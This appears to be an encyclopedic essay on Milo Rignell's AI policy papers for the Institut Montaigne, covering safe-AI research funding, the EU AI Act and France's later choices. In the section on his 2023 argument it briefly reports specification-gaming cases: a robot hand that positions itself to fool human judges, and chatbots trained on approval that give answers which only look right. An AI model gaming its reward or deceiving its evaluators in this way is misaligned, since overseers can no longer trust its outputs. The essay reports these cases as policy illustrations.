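# Milo Rignell's work on AI policy at the Institut Montaigne

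## Milo Rignell's career and the setting of his work

Milo Rignell is a policy analyst who led the work on AI and digital policy at the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, from 2022. He later became head of operations at LightOn, a French AI company. His main contributions to AI governance are two papers from his time at the institute. In April 2023 he argued that France should specialise in safe and trustworthy AI, by which he meant AI that does not endanger people's safety or fundamental rights and that acts for the good of its user and of society. In January 2024 he called for a French AI authority.

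Both papers came early. The first appeared about five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. It was late 2023 before Britain, the United States and Singapore announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and failures. Rignell also made specific, numbered recommendations and attached a sum of money or a named institution to several of them. France and the European Union have since acted on many of the same questions, so a reader can check how well he judged them.

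### From education to AI policy

Rignell has a degree in philosophy, politics and economics from Oxford. In 2015 he co-founded an online education start-up, which his present employer, LightOn, lists as Teech on its staff page, *Our Team*. According to his Institut Montaigne profile, *Milo Rignell*, he also worked for a technology-oriented think tank before joining the institute in 2018 as chief of staff to the director. The French version of the profile gives the more modest title of *chargé de mission*, roughly an adviser attached to the director.

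He then became head of innovation, responsible for testing the institute's policy proposals in practice. One project was an online course in the basics of AI. He and the French NGO Agir pour l'école also built a mathematics programme for primary schools, with an app.

In 2022 Rignell took over digital policy, where his work included four reports on French strategy, covering tech talent, the cybersecurity of communes and small firms, blockchain, and digital infrastructure. In 2021 and 2022 he also wrote several articles on European investment, including some on unlisted companies, sustainable finance and long-term strategy. He was already writing about AI in April 2021, when he and Georgina Wright published an article urging the EU to do more to foster trust in the technology. It appeared on 22 April, one day after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI.

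The date of his departure is uncertain. The author's note in his second AI paper, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), still lists him as a project manager and resident expert in January 2024. LightOn's *Document d'enregistrement* (2024), the prospectus document that France's financial markets regulator approved that October, does not include him among the nine members of the leadership team. He may have joined later or in a more junior post. The think tank now lists him as a senior fellow.

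Four scientists founded LightOn in Paris in 2016 to build an optical processor, a chip that would handle AI calculations with light and use little energy. In 2020 it moved to generative AI. By October 2024 it had 41 employees and sold two products. Paradigm is a ready-made platform that customers can run on their own infrastructure, and Forge is a toolkit for building or adapting a language model to order. Revenue had risen from €1.8 million in 2022 to €8 million in 2023. The company then listed its shares on Euronext Growth, a market for smaller companies. It sells mainly to organisations with sensitive data, in finance, industry, healthcare, defence and the public sector.

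LightOn's co-founder Igor Carron resigned as chairman and chief executive on 9 July 2026, and the company announced it the same day (LightOn, 2026). Jean-Philippe Baert, a software executive, became chief executive, and Marie de Lauzon became chair. Rignell seems to have stayed on. LightOn's staff page still listed him as head of operations in September 2026, but it listed no one under executive management, so the company may not have kept it fully up to date.

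His duties at LightOn cover finance, legal affairs, human resources, and outreach to new customers and policymakers. He therefore still works on AI policy, now for a company that must follow the rules he used to write about. LightOn counted compliance with the AI Act among its business risks in 2024. None of his published biographies mentions an official role in French AI policy, and he is not a member of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs.

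### The Institut Montaigne

Claude Bébéar, the founder of the insurance group AXA, created the Institut Montaigne in 2000. It publishes studies of French and European public policy, organises debates and sometimes runs experiments. In its 2023 brochure, it describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. Its chairman at the time was Henri de Castries, a former head of AXA.

The institute has no party affiliation and is funded by contributions from its members, most of them companies. When Rignell's two AI papers appeared, the members included Google, Microsoft France and Amazon as well as large French industrial groups. The mix was similar in April 2026, when members included Google, Meta, Microsoft France and IBM France alongside Orange, LVMH and L'Oréal.

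Both of Rignell's AI papers for the Institut Montaigne are *notes d'action*, one of the institute's five publication formats. A *note d'action* gives public and private decision-makers recommendations they can carry out on one specific issue, while a full *rapport* is a collective work that looks for long-term solutions. Rignell signed both of his papers alone. The format helps explain why each begins with a primer on the technology, moves to a diagnosis, and then lists things for the French state to do. *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023), his first, ends with ten recommendations, six on research and four on regulation.

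### Destination AI and the case for public literacy

During Rignell's years as head of innovation, the institute made an online course to teach the basics of AI to people with no technical background. The course, called *Objectif IA* in French and Destination AI in English, has reached far more people than any policy paper is likely to. The institute made it with OpenClassrooms, an online teaching company, and the Abeona foundation. The trade publication ActuIA reported that the French course has been free and open to all on the OpenClassrooms site since April 2020.

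The Institut Montaigne puts the number of learners at more than 300,000. That would be a little under half a percent of the French population, a large audience for a course of this kind. The figure does not show how many learners finished the course or what they remembered.

Rignell and Tanya Perelmuter, of the Abeona foundation, made the case for AI literacy in a March 2021 article. In his 2023 paper, Rignell writes that software that decides on loans or screens job applicants embodies some idea of social justice, whether or not its designers meant it to. Search engines and voice assistants answer political and philosophical questions as readily as trivial ones. If he is right, the design of such systems is a matter for citizens as well as engineers, and citizens need to know roughly how the systems work to form a view.

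Even a loan applicant who has taken the course cannot see why the bank's software turned her down. Whether anyone can find out depends on how companies build these systems and what the law requires of them, which became the subjects of Rignell's two AI papers.

### The concepts his papers rely on

Until a few years ago almost every AI system did one job, such as recognising objects in pictures, playing chess or translating. A *general-purpose AI system* can perform many tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. Rignell's usual example is ChatGPT, which can write code, hold a conversation in several languages and solve physics problems.

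The core of such a system is a *foundation model*, a large model that its developers have trained on very broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. The example in the 2024 Institut Montaigne paper is GPT-4, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. ChatGPT was a system that combined GPT-4 with a user interface, internet access and other tools. A delivery company could put the same model into a system that only sorts parcels by address. The distinction between model and system matters for regulation because a flaw in one model can appear in every product that other firms build on it. Lawmakers then have to decide how to divide the burden between the model's developer and those firms.

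Roughly speaking, developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the model learns to predict the next element in a sequence, typically a word or part of a word. When a user asks a question, the model generates words that could plausibly come next. The method also works beyond text. For example, Google's RT-2 model uses a user's request and images from a robot's camera to predict the movements the robot should make. A company that wants better answers in medicine or law can train an existing model further on examples from that field, which is called fine-tuning.

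All of this is machine learning, in which a program learns statistical correlations from examples. The "expert systems" of the 1970s followed rules that people had written, so an engineer could trace a wrong answer to a wrong rule. With machine learning, there is usually no such rule to find. In his 2023 Institut Montaigne paper, Rignell sorts the resulting safety problems into three categories taken from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank.

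*Robustness* is the property of working reliably in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. Rignell illustrates a lack of robustness with a stop sign that someone has altered slightly, for instance with a few strokes of black marker. A human driver still recognizes the sign, but a self-driving car drives on because its image-recognition system has learned which patterns of pixels tend to go with stop signs, and the changes disrupt those patterns. Such accidents can also happen without an attacker, when road conditions differ enough from those in the training data.

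*Explainability* means that a human operator can understand and analyse how a system reaches its results. Developers can see a machine-learning system's outputs and watch its internal values change during training, but they mostly cannot tell what each change does. Rignell gives the example of some systems that learned to diagnose skin cancer from photographs labelled by doctors. Doctors had more often placed a ruler beside malignant tumours to measure them, so the systems learned to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. Such a system can score well on photographs like those in its training set but could misdiagnose many patients in a clinic. A more explainable system would have let its developers find the mistake sooner. The case is also a failure of robustness, because the correlation no longer holds once doctors change how they use rulers.

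The *specification of objectives*, which Rignell notes is also called the alignment problem, is the task of giving a system goals that match what its designers and users want. For example, a video site may want to recommend videos its users wish to see. Its designers cannot measure that directly, so they reward the system each time a user watches a recommended video to the end. The system may then favour videos that are short or sensational, or that flatter the user's strongest opinions, because people finish those. The fault lies in the goal, so better robustness would not help and explainability would only reveal the problem. Rignell expects the difficulty to become more dangerous as systems grow more general and can plan their own ways to reach a goal.

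### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's institutions reached political agreement on it in December 2023. The Act classes a system as high-risk if its use could seriously affect safety or rights, as with software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an approved outside body checks the system against the Act's requirements. The final text also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission's original proposal did not. These duties apply whatever the model is used for and are heaviest for the largest models. The Act binds foreign companies that sell in the EU as well as European ones.

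## The 2023 proposal that France specialise in safe AI

In April 2023 Rignell proposed that France try to lead the world in making general-purpose AI safe, rather than keep trying to beat American and Chinese companies on raw performance. He considers it a security risk to spread a powerful technology whose failures nobody can predict. He also argues that unreliability keeps customers from using AI where it would be most valuable, so whoever solves the problem will have something to sell, and that Europe has some of the skills needed to solve it.

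### The argument for specialising

In Institut Montaigne's *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI* (2023), the English edition of the paper, Rignell starts by comparing the place of general-purpose AI in this century to that of nuclear science in the last. Both promise wealth and military power, and both have peaceful and hostile uses. A system that searches for new medicines can also search for lethal molecules, and repurposing such a system costs far less than taking over a uranium enrichment plant. He therefore considers the risk of misuse, for example by terrorist groups, particularly high.

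Rignell relies on other people's forecasts for the economic stakes. The consultancy PwC expected AI to add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, or about 14%. Goldman Sachs expected generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, to add 7% over ten years and to raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points. The two forecasts cover different things, and together they show little more than that the effect could be large. Rignell offers no estimate of his own and no forecast for jobs. In March 2024, BNP Paribas' private bank published an interview with him, *Institut Montaigne* (2024), which covers the companies that should benefit from AI.

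The nuclear comparison fails in one respect, because the designers of a machine-learning system cannot work out beforehand how it will go wrong. The rest of the argument depends on this difference. The tumour classifiers that learned to spot rulers are one example, and Amazon's CV filter is another. By Rignell's account, Amazon began in 2014 to screen job applications with an algorithm that favoured people who resembled its past recruits. Few of those were women, so the algorithm marked women down, and Amazon noticed only after putting it to use. The algorithm had found what Amazon asked for, but Amazon had mistakenly defined the best candidates as people like those it had hired before.

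He also describes two robot experiments from 2017. In the first, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising one face of the red block as high as possible. The robot turned the block upside down instead. In the second, human judges rewarded a robotic hand when it appeared to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to place itself between the judge and the ball. The second case is more relevant to chatbots because OpenAI also trains ChatGPT on human approval, and a system trained this way can learn to give answers that look right but aren't.

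Turning to the market, Rignell writes that a music service can tolerate a bad recommendation, but an aircraft maker cannot install a system without knowing how it will behave in every situation. When he wrote, only 10 to 15% of industrial companies had managed to put AI into industrial use. General-purpose systems are also unreliable, since they invent facts and misread abstract requests. For example, a program that draws a house in the style of the architect Frank Gehry must also take into account that the house has to stand up.

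Rignell does not expect bigger models to fix this. Developers had found that models improve fairly predictably as they grow, but he argues that safety does not follow the same pattern. His evidence is a chart from TruthfulQA, a 2021 test by Lin and colleagues built around falsehoods that people commonly repeat. It shows that larger models were no more truthful than smaller ones, even at 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This evidence is narrower than his claim, because the test covers common human errors, which a model may well repeat more often as it gets better at imitating human writing. The test also predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show how truthful later models are. Rignell himself attributes much of the recent improvement in ChatGPT and GPT-4 to training on human feedback, a change of method. That supports his view that progress needs new ideas as well as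 size, but it also means that an American company was already supplying some of those ideas.

Rignell then argues that Europe lags behind the United States and China in AI. Private investors put $52.87 billion into AI in the United States in 2021 and $17.21 billion in China, against $6.42 billion in the European Union. The Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, had compared the three that June on 30 measures, including talent, research and hardware, and gave the United States 44.6 points, China 32 and Europe 23.3. Rignell doubts that public money alone could close the gap, because companies now run almost all of the largest AI experiments, which universities once dominated. He concludes that safety is Europe's best way to stand out.

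France's claim to the speciality rests on its heavy industry. Its makers of aircraft, trains and nuclear plants employ engineers whose job is to show that a system will not fail, and some use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The state had already put nearly €100 million into a *Grand Défi* ("Great Challenge"), a research programme on trustworthy AI for critical systems. About €45 million went to Confiance.ai, a group of some 40 companies, start-ups and research centres that was building shared tools for every stage from data collection to final evaluation. The programme also paid for the evaluation platform at LNE, the national testing laboratory. As an example of experience with large models, Rignell cites Bloom, an open language model that more than 1,000 scientists built and trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay.

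The proposal depends heavily on Rignell's claim that a lack of data and computing power would probably handicap Europe less in trustworthy AI than in AI generally. The claim is plausible for audit tools and formal methods, but harder to believe for a safe rival to ChatGPT, because building a model of that class takes the data and computing power Europe lacks.

### Choosing how a model learns human preferences

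Developers now specify an AI system's objectives by building a model of human preferences into it, and Rignell treats the choice of method as political.

He compares three methods. OpenAI has workers, who he says are in Kenya, choose the best of several answers, and ChatGPT learns to give the kind of answer they choose. Anthropic gives its chatbot Claude a dozen or so written principles. A third technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from what she does, and researchers have used it to teach a program to fly a helicopter. Under the first method, a preference is what people say when asked; under the second, it is what a company writes down for them; and under the third, it is what their behaviour suggests. These can differ. For example, a viewer may finish a sensational video that she would never say she wanted.

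He draws an analogy with voting systems. Germany's mixed proportional system encourages coalitions and compromise, while Britain's first-past-the-post system sustains two large parties and lets the winner ignore the loser's voters. Both countries call their system democratic, but the same votes could produce different governments under each.

Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 raters like blunt medical answers and 40 want gentle ones. A system that learns to satisfy the majority will be blunt with everybody. Its developer could instead let each user choose, or look for a style that both groups can accept. No technical measure of performance can settle which approach is right, because each measure is already based on an answer to that question.

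The analogy understates the problem because voters know the rule and can campaign to change it, whereas chatbot users choose neither the raters nor the method. This strengthens the case for public research. Rignell says hardly any existed, since AI researchers drew little on economics, philosophy or psychology, and scholars in those fields were not designing methods that a machine could use. Research can set out the options, but he does not say who should choose among them.

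### Six recommendations and their cost

Rignell put a sum on four of his six research recommendations.

| Recommendation | Sum | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A call to foreign researchers from the highest level of government | None given | Projects under 2 and 3 |
| 2. An advanced research project to build safe general-purpose systems | Up to €100 million at first | France's Fund for Innovation and Industry |
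| 3. A research hub on human preferences | €50 million to €100 million | A national priority research programme |
| 4. A European programme on safe AI | About €1 billion | An EU "flagship", or state aid under relaxed rules |
| 5. Two benchmarks, for general performance and for trustworthiness | €1 million | None given |
| 6. A safety module in publicly funded AI courses | No new sum | A condition on more than €750 million already set aside for training |

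The call to researchers is modelled on "Make Our Planet Great Again", President Macron's 2017 appeal after the United States decided to leave the Paris climate agreement. Rignell believed that many AI researchers were unhappy with employers who put performance before safety. France would offer them money for safety work and promise not to push raw performance beyond the state of the art.

The €100 million project is the centre of the plan. Rignell wanted a public-interest body that could pool staff from universities and companies, hire managers of any nationality and work free of political interference. It was meant to lead to one or two companies whose models could compete with those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The sum looks small for that purpose, since Anthropic had attracted more than $700 million in under a year, according to an appendix to the Institut Montaigne paper.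 Rignell expected the project to raise more from companies, philanthropists and the EU, but it would then have to win over the same private investors whose absence had made him give up on a general race.

The proposed budget for the preferences hub is more proportionate, at about the size of the budget for the existing national AI research programme, which had €73 million over five years. He suggested placing the hub in an established institution such as the École normale supérieure, with Berkeley, OpenAI and Anthropic among the possible partners.

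The two benchmarks, or standard tests, are the cheapest item and perhaps the best value. One would measure how many kinds of task a system can do, as Google's BIG-Bench does with more than 200 tasks. Regulators could use it to decide whether a system counts as general-purpose. The other would measure trustworthiness, for which Rignell cites Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 adventure games in which Berkeley researchers labelled the moral character of each possible action.

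The training module would have been easy to introduce. But according to the paper, EffiSciences, a student-founded association, already ran AI safety courses in France, and several of its students had left for jobs abroad because France had too few. More courses without the research projects would mostly have trained staff for foreign laboratories.

### The trilemma

Rignell placed the proposal in an international context in *AI*, a July 2023 article for the institute's website. He described three conflicting aims: staying at the forefront of the technology, leading in writing the rules for it, and taking precautions against systems that might endanger national or global security. Governments had long prioritised the first, but he thought several were now changing their priorities.

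China had regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI in quick succession, mainly, in Rignell's view, to control information at home. The United States had no real plans for binding rules, but five of the nine priorities in its new research strategy concerned safety and security. Britain came closest to his proposal. In late April 2023, the month his paper appeared, the British government announced £100 million for a task force to develop safe foundation models.

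The French government had instead set aside €40 million for shared generative AI tools, such as pre-trained models, databases and evaluation tools, and planned an international competition on general-purpose AI. Rignell called this approach laissez-faire, objecting that the money came with no direction towards safety. He accepted that France needed the measure to avoid excessive dependence on a few American and Chinese models, but he judged it "largely defensive" and thought France had little chance of truly catching up with the American leaders.

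Rignell suggested that France could spend part of the €40 million on tests of safety and trustworthiness, then use those tests to score the competition, which would become one for *safe* general-purpose AI. He believed that a lead in safety would resolve the trilemma, because the same investment would give France a product to sell, influence over standards and some protection against accidents.

Specialising in safe AI works only if buyers or regulators reward safety. The April paper acknowledges that safe models cost more and take longer to build, which puts them at a disadvantage in an open market, and Rignell looked to European law to correct this. In the article, he acknowledged that the American standards institute NIST was leading the joint work on standards, and warned that European rules without adequate testing tools would stifle innovation. In July he described LNE as a leader in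 AI evaluation, but in January 2024, in the Institut Montaigne paper that called for an evaluation centre, he wrote that France was now behind.

### The case for catching up first

The government had meanwhile asked a commission of experts how to put France at the forefront of AI. Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired it, and its members included Yann Le Cun of Meta and Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French developer Mistral AI. Their report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), came out in March and took the opposite approach.

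The commission argued that if France only used AI developed by others, it would repeat its experience with earlier digital technology and lose control over choices that matter to it. France had produced no global digital company, and its wealth per person grew by 14% between 2001 and 2022, compared with 29% in the United States. The commission wanted €5 billion a year of public investment for five years, a €10 billion investment fund, much more computing power and better pay for researchers. In return, it expected AI to raise annual output by €250 billion to €420 billion after ten years, with generally favourable effects on employment.

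The commission and Rignell agreed more than these figures suggest. Both wanted France to develop its own advantages and not just chase each technical advance, but the commission looked for them mainly in AI that uses less energy. It thought France could become a pioneer in evaluation, and it proposed a world organisation to set binding standards. It also agreed that language models were not yet reliable sources of fact.

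Rignell and the commission differed most on risk. The commission dismissed "horror scenarios", arguing that today's systems will not end humanity. This is a weak answer to Rignell, who was worried about what more capable and autonomous systems might do later. The commission's economic argument is stronger. A country with no leading AI companies has less influence over how others build the technology, and fewer places where safety researchers can work on advanced models.

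France could have paid for both Rignell's national research proposals and the commission's. Rignell's would have cost between €151 million and €201 million, less than 1% of the €25 billion that the commission requested.

### What France paid for

The best record of what followed is an audit by France's public spending watchdog, the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). It lists five schemes for generative AI and computing in the 2023–2025 phase of the national strategy. The largest, for shared generative AI tools, had grown to €58 million, and the state had paid out €9 million of that by the end of June 2025. A €40 million upgrade more than tripled the power of the Jean Zay supercomputer. A separate list of seven schemes covers embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI.

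Neither list contains a project to build a safe general-purpose model, a hub on human preferences, or anything else resembling the €100 million project. Research had its own budget, which may have funded related work. France did use the European state-aid route that Rignell recommended for safe AI, but used it to put €50 million into microelectronics and connectivity.

France made a little more progress on the benchmarks. The research institute Inria led the development of a public ranking of language models adapted to French language and culture, which covers part of what Rignell meant by a performance test. The state planned €36 million for evaluating and securing models, to support the new institute INESIA, but had committed none of it by June 2025. France also won a place in each of the EU's co-funded programmes for AI testing facilities.

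The Cour des comptes found that recruitment of researchers from abroad between 2018 and 2022 fell short of the government's ambitions. Some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with settling in, neither of which an appeal from the president would have changed. The auditors' findings on Bloom give Rignell's proposal more support. They wrote that the model matched GPT-3 but never became anything like ChatGPT because the project lacked strong governance, a consortium of companies and enough money. Rignell's €100 million project was an attempt to supply the governance and the consortium, and at least some of the money.

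The audit gives more reason to doubt his premise that unreliability was holding general-purpose AI back. By late 2025 France was among the five countries with the most widespread AI use, although its companies were not especially advanced in adopting it. People had taken up chatbots despite their faults. The premise may still hold for aircraft controls and other critical systems, where an error can kill people.

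His pessimism about catching up was justified worldwide but excessive within Europe. At the start of 2023, France had one company working on generative models of this kind. By 2025 it had about ten, and it came first in Europe, including Britain, in several rankings. It was also one of seven countries with a system among the world's 200 best. The auditors did not compare France with the United States or China. Dependence on foreign technology was still a political concern in 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records that a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital vulnerabilities heard Mensch on 12 May.

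## His position on the EU AI Act

In his first articles on the AI Act, Rignell doubted that rules alone would achieve much. By 2023 he wanted the EU to extend the rules to the most capable AI systems. France had helped to bring those systems into the draft law, and he asked the French government to complete that work. That November, the government instead tried to keep binding rules for the underlying models out of the Act.

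### The articles of 2021

Rignell and Georgina Wright, the institute's expert on European policy, published *The EU Must Do More to Foster Trust in AI* (2021) a day after the Commission released its draft of the Act. They approved of the draft's aims but feared that tight rules would drive developers to places with looser ones, such as the United States. They mainly objected that a regulation cannot make people trust a technology they do not understand. They proposed no amendments to the draft but asked for public education alongside the law, citing Finland, where an online course launched in 2018 had trained well over 1% of the population. They also had the institute's own course to promote, Destination AI, which then had about 150,000 learners.

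The Act eventually met a small part of this request. From February 2025 it required companies that supply or use AI to make sure their staff understood the technology, but it created no programme for the general public.

Four months later, in *On the European Path to Artificial Intelligence*, Rignell (2021) was more hopeful about regulation. He accepted that Europe was behind in research. At NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, 18 of the 25 institutions with the most papers were American, and no European company made the list. But he thought the EU could export its AI rules, as it had with the GDPR, its data protection law. Global companies might adopt the rules everywhere, or other governments might copy them. He also saw Europeans' high standards for new technology as an advantage, provided the public was well informed, and he took the conspiracy theories about 5G networks as an example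 of what could happen if it wasn't.

IRIS, a French think tank on international affairs, later pointed out a weakness in the comparison with the GDPR. Lawmakers thought they were repeating the GDPR's approach, but Europe lags well behind the American technology giants, and the Act created uncertainty for the few European AI start-ups that were beginning to raise large sums. A rule that may hold back a national champion is harder to defend at home than one that mainly constrains foreign firms.

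Neither article discussed general-purpose systems, although the second mentioned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, as an example of rising computing costs.

### Rules for a system with no fixed use

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes the Act as product-safety law that sorts AI systems into tiers of risk. This approach suits a product with a known purpose, such as a CV screener, whose maker knows that employers will use it to choose between applicants and can test it for that. ChatGPT, by contrast, can both write a birthday message and rank job applicants. If the law regulates only uses, the duties fall on the employer or on a small firm that has built a recruitment tool on top of the model, and neither can inspect or repair the model.

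In the April 2023 Institut Montaigne paper, Rignell argued that general-purpose systems should meet safety requirements from the design stage, whatever people later used them for. France had introduced the term "general purpose AI" into the draft Act in the first half of 2022, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. In recommendation 7, Rignell therefore asked France to see its proposal through, and he set out how the rules should work.

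Any system that might be general-purpose would go through *generality tests*, which try it on a wide range of tasks. The results would show whether it was general-purpose, and might reveal high-risk uses its designers had not foreseen. If a developer did not run the tests, the authority could order them. Rignell suggested basing them on the performance benchmark he proposed in the same paper.

Under the plan, the developer of a system that turned out to be general-purpose would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements "to the extent possible". To keep this manageable, the developer could use one generic risk-management system and one generic conformity assessment. This is the hardest part of the plan to put into practice, because the maker of a CV screener can check whether its training data represent the people who will apply, but the maker of a language model has no particular group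 to check against. Rignell left the technical detail to the European standards bodies, where France led working groups on the attributes of trustworthy AI and on a list of AI risks.

The duties would continue after release. A developer who learned of a high-risk use would have to report it to the regulator and meet the corresponding requirements. If a customer used the system dangerously, the developer would have to ask for a change of use, correct the problem, or restrict or withdraw access. OpenAI can do all of this with ChatGPT, which runs on servers it controls, but the developers of an open model such as Bloom cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

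Rignell exempted tools that are widely used but do only one kind of task, such as speech recognition. He expected the general-purpose category to cover very few models, all of them large and from the biggest companies and laboratories.

He also wanted to spread the rules abroad. The EU and the United States could use their joint Trade and Technology Council to agree on which of their technical standards were equivalent. At the G20, France and the EU could seek a ban on AI systems "not aligned with human interests and the common good", which might become a treaty once experts had settled the definitions. That would be hard. Rignell himself called specifying human preferences an almost unexplored field, and without progress there no government could say which systems the ban covered. For example, a video site's recommendation system may work against its users' interests, but few governments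 would sign a treaty to outlaw it.

In July 2023 Rignell also argued that carefully chosen European requirements would help domestic systems commercially by putting less reliable foreign ones at a disadvantage. This works only if domestic developers find the requirements easier to meet than foreign ones do.

### Audits, a sandbox and an incident database

Recommendations 8 to 10 in the April Institut Montaigne paper concern enforcement, which Rignell wanted France to practise before the law took effect. Under the draft, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems would do their own conformity assessments. Outside bodies would assess systems used as safety components in products that already need outside checks, and some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In both cases the provider would then sign an EU declaration of conformity and put the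 CE mark on the product.

Rignell thought neither companies nor auditors were ready. Audit procedures were far from standardised, and a system that keeps learning needs almost continuous monitoring, whereas most product certification is occasional. He proposed a mock audit with no penalties or damage to a company's reputation, so that auditors could give "(brutally) honest" assessments. He also suggested a smaller pilot with volunteer companies, citing Meta's Open Loop exercise in Estonia as a precedent. In the longer term he expected insurers to add pressure, as they do in aviation, where they cover accidents only if the aircraft meets many standards and passes many audits.

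The mock audit is a sensible idea and would probably cost little compared with a failed launch of the law. It would also help create a market for AI audits. Rignell named Mazars and PwC among the firms that would need to learn to audit AI, and both were members of the Institut Montaigne.

Recommendation 9 called for a regulatory sandbox that was more practical than the pilot Spain had launched in June 2022, which he thought had few technical resources. He wanted LNE, the French national testing laboratory, to test how far new systems complied as well as advise companies, which would face limited legal consequences. The final Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, and protects participants who follow the sandbox's guidance in good faith from administrative fines. How much testing a sandbox offers depends on the staff and equipment each country pays for.

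The incident database in recommendation 10 is modeled on incident reporting in civil aviation. People who work in European aviation must report listed types of incident in a common format. They can also report anything else of interest, and the authority gives these voluntary reports equal attention. Each report comes with an analysis proportionate to the risk, and the authority must receive the first elements of an in-depth analysis within 30 days. Rignell wanted the future French regulator to start a similar database for AI, which the EU could later take over. Because companies might hesitate to reveal their failures, he suggested protecting commercial secrets or making some disclosures compulsory.

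The comparison with aviation is weaker for some kinds of harm. A pilot notices when an engine stops, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns that the software has also rejected most of the other women who applied. The final Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and developers of the most powerful models have a similar duty. It does not set up a shared incident database for the industry, and it generally does not require companies to report near misses, which are among the most useful entries in an aviation database.

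### Measuring discrimination without breaking privacy law

To find out whether software discriminates against a group, an auditor has to know who belongs to it. Suppose a bank's system approves 60% of loan applicants overall, but 65% of those from the ethnic majority and 40% of those from a minority. The bank has reason to investigate that gap, but can't see it without data on applicants' ethnic origin, which is among the kinds of personal data that the GDPR protects most strictly.

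*Algorithmes* (Perelmuter, 2020), an Institut Montaigne report, proposed a solution three years before Rignell raised the problem. Anne Bouverot and Thierry Delaporte, then deputy chief executive of Capgemini, chaired the working group behind it, and Tanya Perelmuter was the general rapporteur. Rignell already worked at the institute, but the report does not list him as a contributor. The group wanted France to replace "fairness through ignorance" with what it called "active fairness". According to the institute's English summary, removing a person's sex from the data achieves little because an algorithm can guess it from purchases of women's products. The group would therefore allow the use of sensitive data, but only to measure bias and evaluate algorithms. Companies would collect the data only from a sample of users, after filing an impact assessment with the CNIL, France's data protection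 authority. An outside body could also collect it for them.

Rignell cited this proposal in 2023 and asked the CNIL to resolve what he saw as a contradiction between the GDPR and the upcoming duty to audit for bias. But he supported a general AI law with audits, whereas the 2020 report's working group had opposed both a general law on algorithmic bias and systematic state checks.

The contradiction was narrower than he suggested, since the Commission's 2021 draft already contained an exception for high-risk systems. Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of these systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This is close to active fairness,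 but does not require providers to use only a sample.

### France changes its position

Negotiators had been working on a rule requiring providers to identify possible high-risk uses and give downstream companies the information they needed to comply. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the talks broke down on 9 November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy suddenly opposed regulating foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

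In a joint paper that month, the three governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI made a similar case in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He compared a foundation model to the programming language C, noting that governments ban malware written in C but not the language itself.

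The comparison is fair for misuse, but it does not address Rignell's concern about faults in the model. Unlike a programming language, a foundation model can give medical advice and learn prejudices from its training data, and only its developer can correct faults at the source. The governments' argument about cost was stronger, since a young company can less easily afford a large compliance department than Google can.

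Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the think tank IFRI, told RFI that during the negotiations France also wanted to protect Mistral, which she called a "French nugget". One of Mistral's co-founders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until May 2022, and so for most of the EU Council presidency that brought general-purpose AI into the draft. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) records that he became a co-founder and shareholder in April 2023 and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. These dates help to explain why critics suspected him of changing the government's mind, though they do not show that he did.

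Rignell seems not to have commented on the dispute in the press, but two people he had consulted for his 2023 paper did. The computer scientist Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe, of the think tank The Future Society, wrote an article in *Le Monde* with Bengio and 11 other specialists, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). They warned that giving up ambitious rules would weaken Europe's historic position.

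According to Thomas Mangin of the news service Agence Europe, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said on 15 November that lawmakers could leave foundation models out of the text and deal with them in later implementing acts. Benifei added that he did not want to delegate the question. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported no progress by 27 November. The political agreement of 9 December kept binding rules for foundation models. According to Fortune (2023), a voluntary "AI Pact" was to fill the gap until the law applied. On 11 December, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

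In his January 2024 paper for the Institut Montaigne, Rignell presented the agreement without criticism. But his tone was more cautious than in 2023, and he warned against excessive procedures and heavy-handed regulation of a sector still taking shape.

### Capability tests and compute thresholds

The Act creates separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, whereas Rignell would have adapted the duties for high-risk systems. Every developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the data used to train the model. Most must also document the model and give information about it to the companies that build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a term the European Commission applies to the most advanced models, must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

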